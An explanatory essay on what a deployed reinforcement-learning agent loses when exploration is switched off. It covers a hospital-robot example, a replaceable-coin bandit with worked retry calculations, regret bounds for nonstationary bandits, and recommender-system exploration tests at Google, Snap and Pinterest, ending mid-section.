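# What a Deployed Learning Agent Loses When It Stops Exploring

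## What it means for an agent to stop exploring

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for building software that learns by acting. A program, called the agent, takes an action, and its surroundings, called the environment, respond. The agent then receives a reward, a number that measures how good the result was. Over many rounds, it adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward. An agent learns how good an action is mostly by taking it, so at some point it has to take actions that don't look best. Exploration means taking such an action for what it may reveal, while exploitation means taking the action that currently looks best.

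Developers often switch off some of an agent's exploration when they deploy it, because exploring tends to give up immediate reward and an agent that already does its job well may seem not to need it. What the agent loses depends on what they switched off, and "stop exploring" can mean at least four things.

### A robot that knows its routes

Suppose a hospital robot carries blood samples from the wards to the laboratory. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation, such as turning left at a junction when the lift is busy. Its reward might be one point per delivery, minus a little for every minute on the way. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) sets out the standard formulation, in which the agent should find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. Waiting for a slow lift can therefore be right if it saves time later. Some agents also learn a world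 model, which predicts what will follow from an action, and use it to compare plans before moving. In most modern agents, the policy is a neural network, and lasting learning happens through weight updates, which change the numbers inside that network. The robot is deployed when it leaves training and starts carrying real samples.

Suppose by then it has learned that the east corridor takes four minutes and the basement takes six. A greedy agent, one that only exploits, always picks the action with the highest estimated value, so this robot always goes east. It may still learn from what it observes. If building work slows the east corridor to seven minutes, the robot's estimate for that corridor drops, and it switches to the basement. But if the hospital clears the basement and that trip drops to three minutes, the robot can't detect the change, because it never goes there.

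The simplest remedy is the ε-greedy rule, under which the robot takes the action it rates highest with probability 1 − ε and a random one with probability ε. The rule is crude because it ignores how far apart the ratings are. With two corridors and ε at 0.1, the robot takes the lower-rated corridor on 5% of trips, whether the ratings are 4.9 and 5.1 or 1 and 9. Murphy compares this with the Boltzmann rule, under which an action's probability rises exponentially with its rating. In his example, that rule picks the lower-rated option 45% of the time when the ratings are close and almost never when they are far apart. Designers can also shrink ε towards zero as the agent learns, which makes sense if the hospital never changes.

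A hospital is a nonstationary environment, meaning that its rewards or dynamics change over time. In *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues (2020) distinguish two views of nonstationarity. In the first, the environment itself depends on time, as when the basement is slow in March and fast in May. In the second, the world follows fixed laws and only seems to change because the agent can't see everything that matters, such as the porters' cleaning schedule. They treat the two as complementary descriptions of the same problem, but the second suggests that the robot should find out about the schedule.

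### Four things that can stop

**The curiosity reward.** Many training setups add a second reward to the one for the task. A curiosity reward pays for novelty, surprise or learning itself; the robot might earn a fraction of a point whenever its world model wrongly predicts what is behind a door. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes the total as

$$r = r^e + \eta_t r^i$$

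where $r^e$ is the reward for the task, $r^i$ is the curiosity reward, and $\eta_t$ is a weight that designers can reduce over time. Removing the curiosity reward means setting $\eta_t$ to zero. Everything else can go on. An ε-greedy robot still takes its occasional random corridor and still updates its weights. It may also still look into the basement because it expects to save time there. This is planned inquiry: seeking information because the agent expects it to help with its task, with no reward for the information itself.

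Exploration can survive without a curiosity reward, and an agent can collect plenty of curiosity reward while exploring badly. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, judge a policy by how well the experience it collects can stand in for the experience that other policies would have collected. They construct one simple environment in which a policy can earn the maximum curiosity reward and still collect experience that serves this purpose less well than another available policy's would. This is true of several standard curiosity rewards, including those for rarely visited states, prediction errors and gains in information. A cruder failure appears in *Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration without Harm from Observational Noise* (2024), where some simulated agents rewarded for prediction errors went round in circles, fixated on walls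 that changed at random. The hospital robot might get stuck in the same way in front of a waiting-room television.

The effect of removing the curiosity reward also depends on when the designers remove it. In many agents, reward affects behaviour only through weight updates. If the robot's weights no longer change, deleting the reward does not change its behaviour, and the robot keeps whatever inquisitive habits it learned in training. But deleting the reward can immediately change the behaviour of an agent that scores possible plans by their predicted reward just before acting.

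Engineers routinely switch off **exploratory actions**. A common training method in robotics adds random noise to the action the policy recommends, so that the robot steers slightly left or right of its usual line. The amount of noise sets the policy spread, meaning how random the policy's actions are, which researchers measure by standard deviation (sigma) or entropy. Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues (2024) say in *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* that it is common to train with the noise and deploy without it, because random controllers typically fall short of the standards for reliability, safety and traceability in fields such as autonomous driving and industrial plants. With little noise, the policy in training is close to the deployed one, but learning can become very slow or settle on a poor solution. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy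 Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) extends the analysis to tasks with constraints and works out how much experience the agent needs before the noiseless policy is the best one that satisfies them. These guarantees apply to the environment in which the agent trained and don't cover later changes, such as a hospital rearranging its corridors.

Maze experiments in Sutton (1990), *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, show what a greedy agent can and can't learn. The agents learned a world model and practised in it, taking ten simulated steps for every real one. One version was greedy. Another had a bonus for neglected actions, proportional to $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of time steps since the agent last tried that action in that place. Roughly, the agent revisits a corridor that looks worse by $d$ once the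 bonus exceeds $d$, so doubling $d$ quadruples the wait.

In the first experiment, Sutton blocked the short path after 1,000 steps and opened a longer one. Both agents reliably found the detour after about 800 further steps. In the second, he let the agents learn a long path for 3,000 steps, then opened a shortcut and left the long path open. Only the agent with the bonus found the shortcut. The greedy agent kept learning and kept practising in its model, but the model still had a wall where the opening now was, and nothing on the agent's usual route revealed the error. Before the shortcut opened, the agent with the bonus earned reward at a slightly lower rate, and Sutton notes that in a world that never changes it would eventually do worse than the greedy one. The mazes were small enough for the agents to store everything in tables. The bonus was also both a kind of curiosity reward and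 the only source of exploratory actions on real trips, so taking it away removed both.

A model whose weights are fixed at release can still use what is in its context or memory. In Murphy's general picture of an agent, the internal state changes at every step as observations come in, while the learning algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters on a slower time scale. A robot with fixed weights can therefore store the fact that lift 2 is out of order and avoid it all afternoon, but if its memory resets overnight, it will go back to lift 2 in the morning.

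The robot could also keep taking random corridors with its weights fixed, but it would lose most of the benefit. A discovery would help only while it stayed in memory, unless the developers collected the robot's records and used them in a later round of training. Many developers do something similar, an approach called train-then-fix here: they train an agent, release it with fixed weights, and retrain it when it performs poorly. Under train-then-fix, somebody still has to gather information about the basement, even if the robot itself doesn't learn from it.

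**In-episode exploration** means trying things out and adapting within a single episode, with or without weight updates. An episode is one run of a task from start to finish, here a single delivery. If the robot is sent to a new wing that isn't on its map, it might try a door, find it locked, remember that, and go on to the next. An agent with fixed weights can do this if training has produced a policy that searches, but training often doesn't. Murphy notes that policies with a memory typically do not plan to gather information, but that such behaviour can arise through meta-learning, in which an agent trains on many related tasks and learns how to adapt to a new one.

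A robot can lose this ability and still explore in the other senses. Montenegro and colleagues analyse a method that makes small random changes to the policy's parameters at the start of each run, then follows the altered policy without adding more noise during the run. A delivery robot using this method could take a slightly different path on every trip and learn from comparing the trips, but within a single trip it might keep pushing at the same locked door until somebody came to help.

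| What stops | What the robot can still do | Loss it could cause |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity reward | Take random detours; look into the basement to save time | Outdated knowledge, if nothing else leads the robot to look |
| Exploratory actions | Learn from whatever happens on its usual route | Outdated knowledge; perhaps lost plasticity |
| Weight updates | Remember today's broken lift; search for a way round | Outdated knowledge that lasts until retraining |
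| In-episode exploration | Vary its route between trips and learn from the results | Failure in unfamiliar situations |

### Why stop, and what it might cost

Exploratory actions can do harm. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) notes that with no noise added to a known route, a robot never falls off the cliff and a helicopter never crashes, but neither discovers anything better. A reward for novelty can also compete with the goal that the designers intended and, if it persists, may pull the policy away from the best one for the task. In *The technical alignment problem* (revised 2026), Steven Byrnes thinks such a reward is dangerous enough in a very capable agent that he would turn it off once the agent is sufficiently intelligent.

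However, stopping exploration has three suspected drawbacks. The agent's knowledge may become outdated, as with the cleared basement. The agent may also lose plasticity, which is a network's ability to learn new things. Plasticity can decline during training, and too little exploration may make the decline worse. A robot with this problem would learn the new wing slowly or badly even after many trips through it. Finally, the agent may fail in unfamiliar situations because it doesn't try alternatives when its first guess is wrong.

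How much these losses matter for safety depends partly on competition. If an agent performs almost as well with curiosity turned off, a cautious developer can turn it off without losing customers. But if the agent becomes noticeably worse, a rival who leaves curiosity on has the better product, and every other developer has a reason to leave it on too. Are the losses large enough to create that pressure?

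Each of the following cases isolates one loss from stopping exploration, or one reason to think the loss is small. A coin that somebody may have replaced illustrates outdated knowledge with a few lines of arithmetic, and a video recommender shows the same loss with real users. Cursor Tab, which suggests edits to programmers, and the ride-hailing company Lyft show what happens when a product keeps learning after release. A simulated walker on changing ground illustrates plasticity. Game levels that an agent never saw in training test it in unfamiliar situations, and ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, does the same for models with fixed weights. An imagined AI that invents solar cells raises the possibility that planned inquiry could replace a curiosity reward. In the last case, two firms compete for the same users, and one has to decide whether exploring is worthwhile.

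## A coin that may be replaced: the price of outdated knowledge

The greedy hospital robot never found out that the basement had become faster. A coin game from *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Marklund and colleagues, 2023) shows how much reward an agent can lose through that kind of ignorance. The game is a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs and sees only the payoff of the option it chose. Here the options are two coins. Coin 1 pays 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, and the agent knows this. Coin 2 comes from a bag in which half the coins always pay 1 and the other half always pay 0. At each step, with probability q, someone swaps coin 2 for a new one from the bag without telling the agent.

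Suppose q is 0.001 and the agent has just tossed coin 2 and got nothing. The chance that coin 2 pays on the next toss is 0.0005, so a greedy agent switches to coin 1. Its estimate for coin 2 then rises over time, because the coin is more likely to have been swapped, but it never exceeds 0.5, so the agent never goes back. Although the agent knows the rules and reasons correctly about the odds, it earns 0.8 per step forever, while coin 2 would pay 1 about half of the time. An agent that always knew which kind of coin was on the table would average 0.9.

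### What a retry is worth

Kumar and colleagues conclude that the best agent must eventually toss coin 2 again, but they don't work out how long it should wait or how much it gains by doing so. The calculation below uses only their rules.

Let n be the number of steps from a failure to the next toss of coin 2. The chance that nobody has swapped the coin in that time is (1 − q)^n. If somebody has, the current coin is good with probability one half. So at the retry, coin 2 is good with probability

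$$b = \frac{1-(1-q)^n}{2}$$

If the coin is bad, the agent gets 0 where coin 1 would have given 0.8 on average, and it starts waiting again. If the coin is good, the agent keeps tossing it until it fails. A coin turns from good to bad with probability q/2 per step, so the run contains 2/q wins on average, or 2,000 when q is 0.001. Kumar and colleagues give 1,000 steps, which is the average life of a single coin, but half of the replacements are also good and prolong the run. Each win gives 0.2 more than the average toss of coin 1.

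Every cycle therefore ends in exactly one failure, which costs 0.8, and with probability b it also contains wins worth 0.4/q. It lasts n steps plus an average of 2b/q. Dividing the gain by the length shows how much the agent earns per step above 0.8:

$$\frac{0.4b/q-0.8}{n+2b/q}$$

The agent only has to choose n. This is because coin 2 is the better bet after a win for any q below 0.4, and after a failure only the time since that failure matters.

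| q | Average life of a coin | Best wait n | Chance b that the retry succeeds | Average payoff per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 steps | 128 | 0.06 | 0.894 |
| 0.01 | 100 steps | 42 | 0.17 | 0.880 |
| 0.1 | 10 steps | 15 | 0.40 | 0.834 |
| 0.2 | 5 steps | 15 | 0.48 | 0.808 |
| 0.25 or more | 4 steps or fewer | never retry | – | 0.800 |

When q is 0.001, exploring recovers nearly all of the 0.1 gap between the greedy agent and the all-knowing one, even though 94% of retries fail. When q is 0.1, it recovers about a third. When q is 0.25 or more, it recovers nothing, because a retry is worthwhile only if b is greater than 2q, and b is always below one half.

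For small q, the best wait is close to 4/√q, so when coins last 100 times as long, the best wait is only 10 times as long. As swaps become more frequent, the best wait falls to a minimum of about 14 steps near q = 0.15. It then lengthens again, because a retry that gains little on average is worth making only once the old coin has almost certainly been replaced.

The value of exploring also depends on how good the familiar option is. If coin 1 pays with probability p instead of 0.8, exploring helps only when q is below (1 − p)/p, and it adds at most (1 − p)/2 per step. When p is 0.99, q must be below about 0.01, and the gain is at most 0.005 per step. An agent that is already nearly perfect therefore has little to gain from exploring, which supports the developer who thinks a mature agent can stop. But this result relies on the fact that no option in the coin game can pay more than 1. A deployed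 agent usually has no such ceiling, and neither it nor its developer can be sure how good the neglected option has become.

An agent that maximized only its total winnings and planned far enough ahead would choose the 128-step wait as planned inquiry, even without a curiosity reward. The loss in the table therefore comes from giving up exploratory actions, not from removing that reward.

### How long the information lasts

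When q is 0.999, a toss of coin 2 reveals what kind of coin it was, but it has almost certainly been replaced by the next step, so the best agent never tosses it. *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2022) calls information durable, roughly, to the extent that an observation made now still helps to predict later rewards. An agent should give up more immediate reward for durable information than for information that soon expires.

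An agent that doesn't know q has a harder job, and Kumar and colleagues argue that it should put some of its effort into learning how fast its world changes. Its estimate can be somewhat wrong without losing it much. By the formula above, an agent that always waits 15 steps averages 0.873 when q is 0.001, against 0.894 for the best wait. When q is 0.3, it averages 0.793, against 0.8 for never exploring, which is the best choice there. In this game, at least, an agent loses much less by exploring at the wrong rate than by not exploring when information is durable.

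Exploring can also greatly reduce what an agent earns, as Liu and colleagues show with Thompson sampling, a widely used method. At each step, the agent draws one plausible value for each option from its current beliefs and picks the option with the highest draw. It therefore tries options it is unsure about and explores less as its uncertainty shrinks, which works well in a world that doesn't change. In their version of the game, coin 1 pays a dollar with probability 0.99, and coin 2 is replaced with probability 0.99 at every step. The agent can never stay certain about coin 2, so it tosses that coin at least 49.5% of the time and earns at most 75 cents per step, while an agent that stuck to coin 1 would earn 99 cents. With enough fast-changing coins, nearly all of them worthless, Thompson sampling earns at most 2 cents per step.

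In predictive sampling, an alternative to Thompson sampling, the agent draws a plausible sequence of all future rewards, calculates the reward it would expect from each coin now if that sequence were true, and picks the coin with the highest estimate. If coin 2 stays in place for a long time, its future results give a lot of information about its present state, so the estimates vary widely and the agent sometimes tries it. If someone replaces coin 2 at nearly every step, those results give almost no information about its present state. Its estimate then stays between 0.245 and 0.755, always below coin 1's 0.99, so the agent always tosses coin 1. In an environment that doesn't change, predictive sampling and Thompson sampling behave identically.

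Coins change abruptly, but many payoffs drift. To model drift, both groups use AR(1) bandits, in which an option's average payoff θ moves at each step according to

$$\theta_{t+1} = \eta\,\theta_t + Z_{t+1}$$

where Z is random noise and η says how much of the old value survives. At η = 1 there is no drift and information lasts for ever. At η = 0, each value is independent of the last and information is useless a step later. Predictive sampling spreads its draws less widely than Thompson sampling, and the formula for the spread shows how much less. For an option that the agent hasn't tried for a long time, with the settings that Kumar and colleagues used, the variance of the draws is about 56% of Thompson sampling's at η = 0.9, 13% at 0.5 and 0.5% at 0.1. At η = 0 the agent is simply greedy.

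Kumar and colleagues ran both methods for 200 steps on two such options, with η ranging from 0.1 to 0.9. Predictive sampling chose the option with the higher estimate more often and earned more at every setting, and its lead grew as information became less durable. Liu and colleagues found the same over 1,000 steps when the two options drifted at different speeds.

One test compared predictive sampling with several other algorithms, including a naive version of Thompson sampling that assumes the world never changes. The first option had the higher long-run average reward, 0.65, but its reward fluctuated quickly. The second averaged 0.55 and changed slowly, so a period of high reward could last. Naive Thompson sampling gradually stopped choosing the second option and explored the least. The algorithms designed for changing environments kept choosing it often, whether or not its reward was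 high. Predictive sampling chose it less often than they did, but more when its reward was high, and collected the most reward.

The experimenters gave these agents the true parameters of the drift, which deployed agents lack. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that predictive sampling depends on such knowledge. They also describe a case in which the method doesn't respond at all to how long information stays useful, where an option's payoff is free of noise and resets at regular intervals. The experiments are therefore good evidence that an agent should explore less when information expires quickly, but weaker evidence that an agent in a messy environment could tell when its information expires quickly.

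The durability of what an agent learns also matters when actions have delayed consequences. Kumar and colleagues built a small world with ten states and three actions, whose effects changed at random. Their agent always took the action with the highest value, but it raised the value of every action slightly at each step, so that neglected actions eventually had the highest value. Sutton's bonus had a similar effect in the mazes. The increase that worked best was larger when the world changed faster. They didn't test an agent that shrinks the increase towards zero, because by their argument it would eventually learn too slowly to keep up.

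### Changes that the agent can see without acting

Suppose the agent sees coin 2 tossed at every step, whether or not it has bet on it. A greedy agent then loses nothing by not exploring. It bets on coin 2 whenever that coin's last toss paid and on coin 1 otherwise, which earns an average of 0.9 − q/4 as long as q is below 0.4. At q = 0.1 that is 0.875, more than the best explorer in the table can earn.

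*An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (Min and Russo, 2023) proves more generally that a greedy agent earns at least as much as one that uses Thompson sampling when the agent's actions don't affect what it observes. Its example is an investor who can read every share price in the newspaper, whether or not she owns the share, and whose trades are too small to move the market. She has to keep learning, but she has no reason to buy a share just to find out how it performs.

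They also show that much of the change in a world may not matter. In one simulation, modelled on online experiments that compare two versions of a product, the payoffs of both options rose and fell together while the difference between them drifted slowly. The payoffs were extremely volatile, but the better option changed only five times in 1,000 periods. The speed of the shared swings had almost no effect on how well the learning algorithms did. Similarly, if the whole hospital is slower on Mondays, the robot doesn't need to retest the basement every Monday.

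A developer can use this to judge how much an agent would lose by not exploring. An agent that trades on public prices may lose nothing. The loss falls on agents that can learn about their alternatives only when they or other agents try them. If a thousand copies of an agent face the same coin 2, one copy can retry it and share the results with the rest, so exploring barely lowers the average reward per copy.

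### The loss that no agent can avoid

Researchers measure performance in bandit problems by regret, the total shortfall compared with an agent that always knows which option is best at that moment. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, calculated how small it can be when payoffs change. They add up, over all steps, the largest change in any option's average payoff, and call the limit on this sum the variation budget, V. With K options and T steps, the lowest regret that any method can guarantee is of order

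$$(K V)^{1/3}\, T^{2/3}$$

This loss is a worst case. For any method, some pattern of change within the budget causes a loss at least that large, up to a constant factor. The paper also presents a method that comes close to this limit. It runs a standard learning algorithm, but discards everything it has learned at fixed intervals and starts again. The paper describes a tension between remembering and forgetting, because old observations reduce noise but may be out of date.

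Dividing the bound by T gives a loss per step of order (KV/T)^(1/3). If the total amount of change is fixed, this shrinks towards zero as T grows, though more slowly than in a world that never changes, where regret grows like √T or even log T. If the world keeps changing at a steady rate, V grows in proportion to T and the loss per step never shrinks to zero. The coin game changes at a steady rate, so even the best explorer stays below 0.9.

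An agent that has stopped exploring loses more than the bound requires if a neglected option improves even once. If coin 2 turned good and stayed good, the greedy agent would lose 0.2 at every step from then on, or 200,000 over a million steps. For T of one million, T^(2/3) is only 10,000, although the comparison is rough because the bound leaves out a constant.

The bound is so high partly because V can consist of many changes too small to notice without a lot of exploration. When there are N abrupt changes instead, the bound is lower. *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs* (Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues, 2025) proves that it is of order √(ANT), where A is the number of options. *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits* (Besson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2019) translates this into a rule of thumb that the agent should try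 every option, even one that is clearly doing badly, about once every √(AT/N) rounds. In the coin game, T/N is proportional to 1/q, so the 4/√q wait follows the same square-root law.

Besson and colleagues also explain why no algorithm can avoid this loss. They cite a theorem by Garivier and Moulines that if a method has regret R over T steps in some unchanging world, there is a similar world with at most two changes in which its regret is at least T/R, up to a constant. A method with very low regret in the unchanging world must rarely try the inferior options, so it fails to detect when one of them becomes the best. For this reason, an agent tuned to perform very well in a stable test environment can do poorly if conditions change after release.

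### Exploring only after a surprise

Regular retries waste effort while nothing is changing. An agent could waste less effort by exploiting until something unexpected happens and exploring only then. Steinparz, Schmied and colleagues (2022) test this idea in *Reactive Exploration to Cope with Non-Stationarity in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent learns to predict what it will see next and, where useful, what reward it will get. It gets a curiosity reward for prediction errors, so when the world changes, the errors jump and the agent is drawn towards whatever has changed.

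The main tests used a grid world where green items were worth +1 and red ones −1. In the hardest test, the experimenters swapped the colours of the items and the background every 500,000 steps. An agent trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, failed whenever the colours changed and recovered at once when the old ones returned. With the curiosity reward, it adapted quickly to the new colours as well. The curiosity reward had to be weighted carefully, because the agent barely explored when the weight was too low and did nothing else when it was too high.

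The experimenters also trained agents with DQN, using an ε-greedy rule with a shrinking ε, so the agents explored less over time. These agents broke down when the values of the items were reversed. They recovered when the experimenters restarted the random actions at each reversal and also shortened the agents' memory of old experience. Because the experimenters made both changes together, the test doesn't show how much of the recovery was due to exploration. Restarting the random actions at each reversal also required someone to know when the values had changed.

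In all of these tests, though, both kinds of item were common and easy to reach, so an agent going about its usual business soon met one that no longer matched its predictions. A neglected option produces no such errors. After coin 2 fails, the agent goes back to coin 1, which wins 80% of the time, as predicted. If someone then swaps coin 2 for a good one, the agent's predictions about coin 1 remain as accurate as before. The failure itself is a surprise after a long run of wins, but it triggers exploration when coin 2 is almost certainly still bad. An agent that explored only then would eventually settle at 0.8, like the greedy one.

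Bandit researchers who build change detectors have run into the same limit. *Nearly Optimal Adaptive Procedure with Change Detection for Piecewise-Stationary Bandit* (2018) combines a detector with a standard algorithm but still makes the agent sample every option regularly, because otherwise it can't quickly detect changes in the ones it rarely tries. Huang and colleagues, whose framework accepts a wide range of detectors, also force the agent to try each option on a schedule. In *Diminishing Exploration*, Li, Hsieh and Huang (2024) reduce the reward lost to forced exploration by using a declining exploration rate, which doesn't require knowing in advance how many changes to expect. In their simulations, this generally beats a constant rate.

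Besson and colleagues point to two situations in which an agent can do without the forced tries. In the first, neglected options can only get worse. In the second, all options change at the same moment, so a surprise on the familiar route indicates that the others have changed too. A robot that explores only when surprised would suit a hospital that refits every corridor over the same weekend, but not one that clears only the basement, because the robot's usual route would stay the same.

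## A video recommender with and without exploration

Unlike the coin game, which has two options and fixed rules, a short-video platform has billions of options, and creators keep adding more. Its recommender constantly has to decide whether to show a viewer a video it knows little about. In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied this decision on a Google platform with billions of users. They compared the usual recommender, which had no deliberate exploration, with versions that explored. None of them used curiosity rewards, and all kept learning from what viewers did. The usual recommender was therefore in effect a greedy agent, and the comparison isolates the loss from giving up exploratory actions.

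### How a greedy recommender stops learning

The platform chooses videos in three stages. Retrieval programs pick out hundreds of candidates, a ranking model scores them, and a final program arranges the results. The ranking model is a neural network that learns from viewing records to predict, for example, whether a user will finish a video. Those records cover only videos that the system chose to show, so the model learns nothing about the rest. This creates what researchers call a feedback loop, in which viewers like a video, the model scores similar videos higher, and the system shows more of them and collects more records about them.

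A new video can get stuck like coin 2 after a failure. Jeon, Lyu and colleagues, who work on Facebook Reels, Meta's short-video service, point out in *Epinet for Content Cold Start* (2024) that many recommenders store a single best guess about each video and no measure of how uncertain that guess is. If the first guess about a new video is too low, the system never shows it.

The loop can also change what users want. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) simulated a user whose interest in an item grew or shrank depending on whether she clicked on it. With every method except purely random selection, the five recommendations quickly narrowed to the five items in which her interest grew fastest. Methods that explored narrowed more slowly than one that knew her interests perfectly. But the researchers found that adding random exploration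 can speed up the narrowing, because it helps the system discover those items. A steady supply of new items can prevent the narrowing if the system limits how often it shows each one.

### Why an ordinary test shows mainly the cost

Companies usually test a change by splitting users at random into two groups, called arms, and giving one the new version. This works badly for exploration. Suppose the exploring arm shows a new cooking video to a thousand people, and they love it. The recommender has evidence that the video is good, so it starts showing the video to users in the other arm too. Both arms benefit from the discovery, but only users in the exploring arm were also shown new videos they didn't like. The difference between the arms therefore reflects those bad recommendations but leaves out much of the benefit of exploring.

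Su and colleagues solved this by splitting the videos along with the users. In a 5% test, each of two arms has its own 5% of users and 5% of videos, and its users see only those videos, so a discovery in one arm can't reach the other. The percentages match because 5% of users exploring the entire stock would barely change it, whereas 5% of users exploring 5% of the videos affect those videos about as much as all users would affect the entire stock. The researchers also kept each creator's videos in one arm.

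Splitting the stock also leaves viewers with fewer good matches. In *The Price of Isolation*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this effect at Snap by running the same recommender in every arm. When they cut the share of creators available to a group of viewers from 70% to 10%, viewing time on new and little-seen posts fell by 12.3%, and the number of posts that viewers finished fell by 19.0%. Most of this cancels out if both arms have equally small stocks. But the test then measures exploration with fewer good matches than on the real platform, so Google's percentages may not carry over exactly to a full launch.

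### More videos found an audience

In Google's main test, the exploring arm reserved some recommendation slots for videos that were new or had received little response, choosing ones similar to what each user had watched before. The usual system filled the remaining slots. Once a video had received a set number of positive interactions, it was no longer eligible for the reserved slots and had to compete with all other videos. Su and colleagues counted only the interactions after that point, so the extra exposure didn't directly inflate the results.

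In the exploring arm, 119.4% more videos passed 100 positive interactions within seven days, and 58.5% more passed 1,000. Over three months, 48.2% more videos passed 10,000 interactions, 51.0% more passed one million and 53.8% more passed ten million. The increase stayed at about 50% across the three-month thresholds, whereas it would have shrunk at the higher ones if exploration had mostly turned up mediocre videos. This suggests that the greedy recommender had been missing future hits as well as videos with a small following.

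Some of the increase came from creators, though. The gap between the arms widened during the test, and Su and colleagues found that creators in the exploring arm were making more videos that went on to succeed. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Fresh Content Needs More Attention*, saw a similar response in a one-month Google test with a single reserved slot, where uploads rose and kept rising. This benefits a platform, but it comes from rewarding creators with an audience. A hospital robot that explored the basement would not get this benefit, because its visits don't improve the corridors. Su and colleagues don't separate the creators' response from the effect of better information, so 50% probably overstates what better information alone achieved.

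In the single-slot test, exploration lowered total time on the platform by 0.12% and raised time spent on small creators' videos by 5.5%. Even such a small loss in total time matters if users can easily leave for a rival.

Google has since tried to explore more selectively. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Item Level Exploration Traffic Allocation in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* that giving every new item the same exposure wastes views on items that would have succeeded anyway and on weak items that never will. Their system, now in use, predicts how much exposure each item needs before the main recommender can take over.

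### Does a larger stock satisfy users?

If more videos succeed, that might only mean that users spread the same attention more thinly. To find out whether users benefit, Su and colleagues ran a second test. For four weeks, 5% of traffic went to the usual recommender and 5% to a version that hid a random part of the video stock from each user. The hidden part stayed the same for each user but differed between users, so no video disappeared for everybody. The retrieval programs also returned extra candidates, so that the ranking model still had as many to rank.

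The outcome was the number of satisfied daily users, meaning people who used the platform that day and whose interactions Google's model of survey answers classed as satisfying. It fell significantly, and the drop grew over the four weeks. The drop was roughly proportional to the reduction in the number of videos able to find an audience. Su and colleagues infer that enabling more videos to find an audience would raise satisfaction, but they warn that the relationship may hold only within a certain range and that the benefit may level off.

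The evidence that exploration makes users more satisfied is indirect, because neither test measured that effect. One test showed that exploration increases the number of successful videos, and the other showed that having fewer of them hurts users. The second test removed videos at random, so users lost old favourites as well as new videos, and losing a favourite may hurt more than gaining an unfamiliar video helps.

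Snap ran a similar removal test and found a small effect. Hiding 5% of the catalogue from each viewer had no detectable effect on viewing time, and hiding 10% reduced it by 1.18%, with a margin of error of 0.71 points. Shen and colleagues have a simple explanation for why the loss is so much smaller than the cut. A viewer mostly cares about the best matches available to her. A random 10% cut removes her very best match only one time in ten, and the next best is usually almost as good. If exceptional matches are rare but not too rare, the proportional loss is

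$$1 - p^{1/\alpha}$$

where p is the share of the stock that remains and α is larger when exceptional matches are rarer. Their estimate for viewing time, α = 14.9, came from the split-stock test and predicts a loss of 0.7% from a 10% cut, which is within the margin of error. In the other direction, a stock 50% larger would raise viewing time by about 2.8%. That stretches the formula well beyond what Snap tested, but it gives a sense of how a large change in the stock could become a modest change for users.

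The formula doesn't include the size of the platform. Under this formula, a 10% cut causes the same loss whether the stock holds a million videos or a billion, so having a vast stock doesn't reduce the need for new videos. Under other assumptions about how common exceptional matches are, the loss shrinks as the stock grows, in some cases very slowly. We can't tell from Shen and colleagues' data which assumption is right.

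Pinterest, where users save and share images, measured the value of new content more directly. In *PinEqualizer*, Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues (2026) rejected Google's split because it would have taken too many resources across Pinterest's many products, and because users' responses to a fraction of the content are a poor guide to their responses to all of it. Instead, they limited one group of users to content that existed before the test began. They gave the other group new content as well, but removed an equal amount of randomly chosen content so that both groups had the same amount available. The group with new content had 18.5% more successful shopping sessions, a gain several times larger than in other sessions. However, even a greedy recommender would find some of the new content, because it resembles older content that did well. The Pinterest test therefore measures the value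 of staying up to date, and exploration accounts for only part of that value.

### Turning uncertainty into exploration

Reserved slots are a blunt method because they show new videos whether or not the recommender's predictions for them are uncertain. Su and colleagues also tried a neural linear bandit, which explores most where the model has the least evidence. It works in four steps.

1. The ranking network converts each pairing of a user and a video into a list of 128 numbers, φ, that summarises what matters for the prediction. In an ordinary recommender, the last layer of the network turns this list into a score.
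2. During training, the system keeps a running tally, Σ, of the lists it has seen. The tally records which kinds of pairing are common in the data and which are rare.
3. For each candidate video, the system compares the new list with the tally and calculates a variance, σ²φᵀΣ⁻¹φ. This is small if the system has seen many similar pairings and large if it has seen few.
4. The system draws a random score from a bell curve centred on the network's usual prediction, with that variance, and ranks the videos by the scores it has drawn.

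This is a form of Thompson sampling. In the simplest case, the system treats every video as unrelated to the others, so a video's tally is the number of times n that the system has shown it, and the standard deviation of its score is σ/√n. Google set σ² to 10. Suppose the network gives a familiar video, shown 1,000 times, a 50% chance that the user will finish it, and a new video, shown 10 times, a 38% chance. These correspond to scores of 0 and −0.5 on the system's scale. A greedy recommender always puts the familiar video first. The bandit draws the two scores with standard deviations of 0.1 and 1, so the new video comes first about 31% of the time. If the network still gives the new video a 38% chance after 1,000 showings, that video comes first only about once in 5,000 draws. The real system learns faster than this because evidence about one video also reduces its uncertainty about similar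 ones.

As intended, the calculated uncertainty was higher for newer and less popular videos. It hardly depended on how active the user was.

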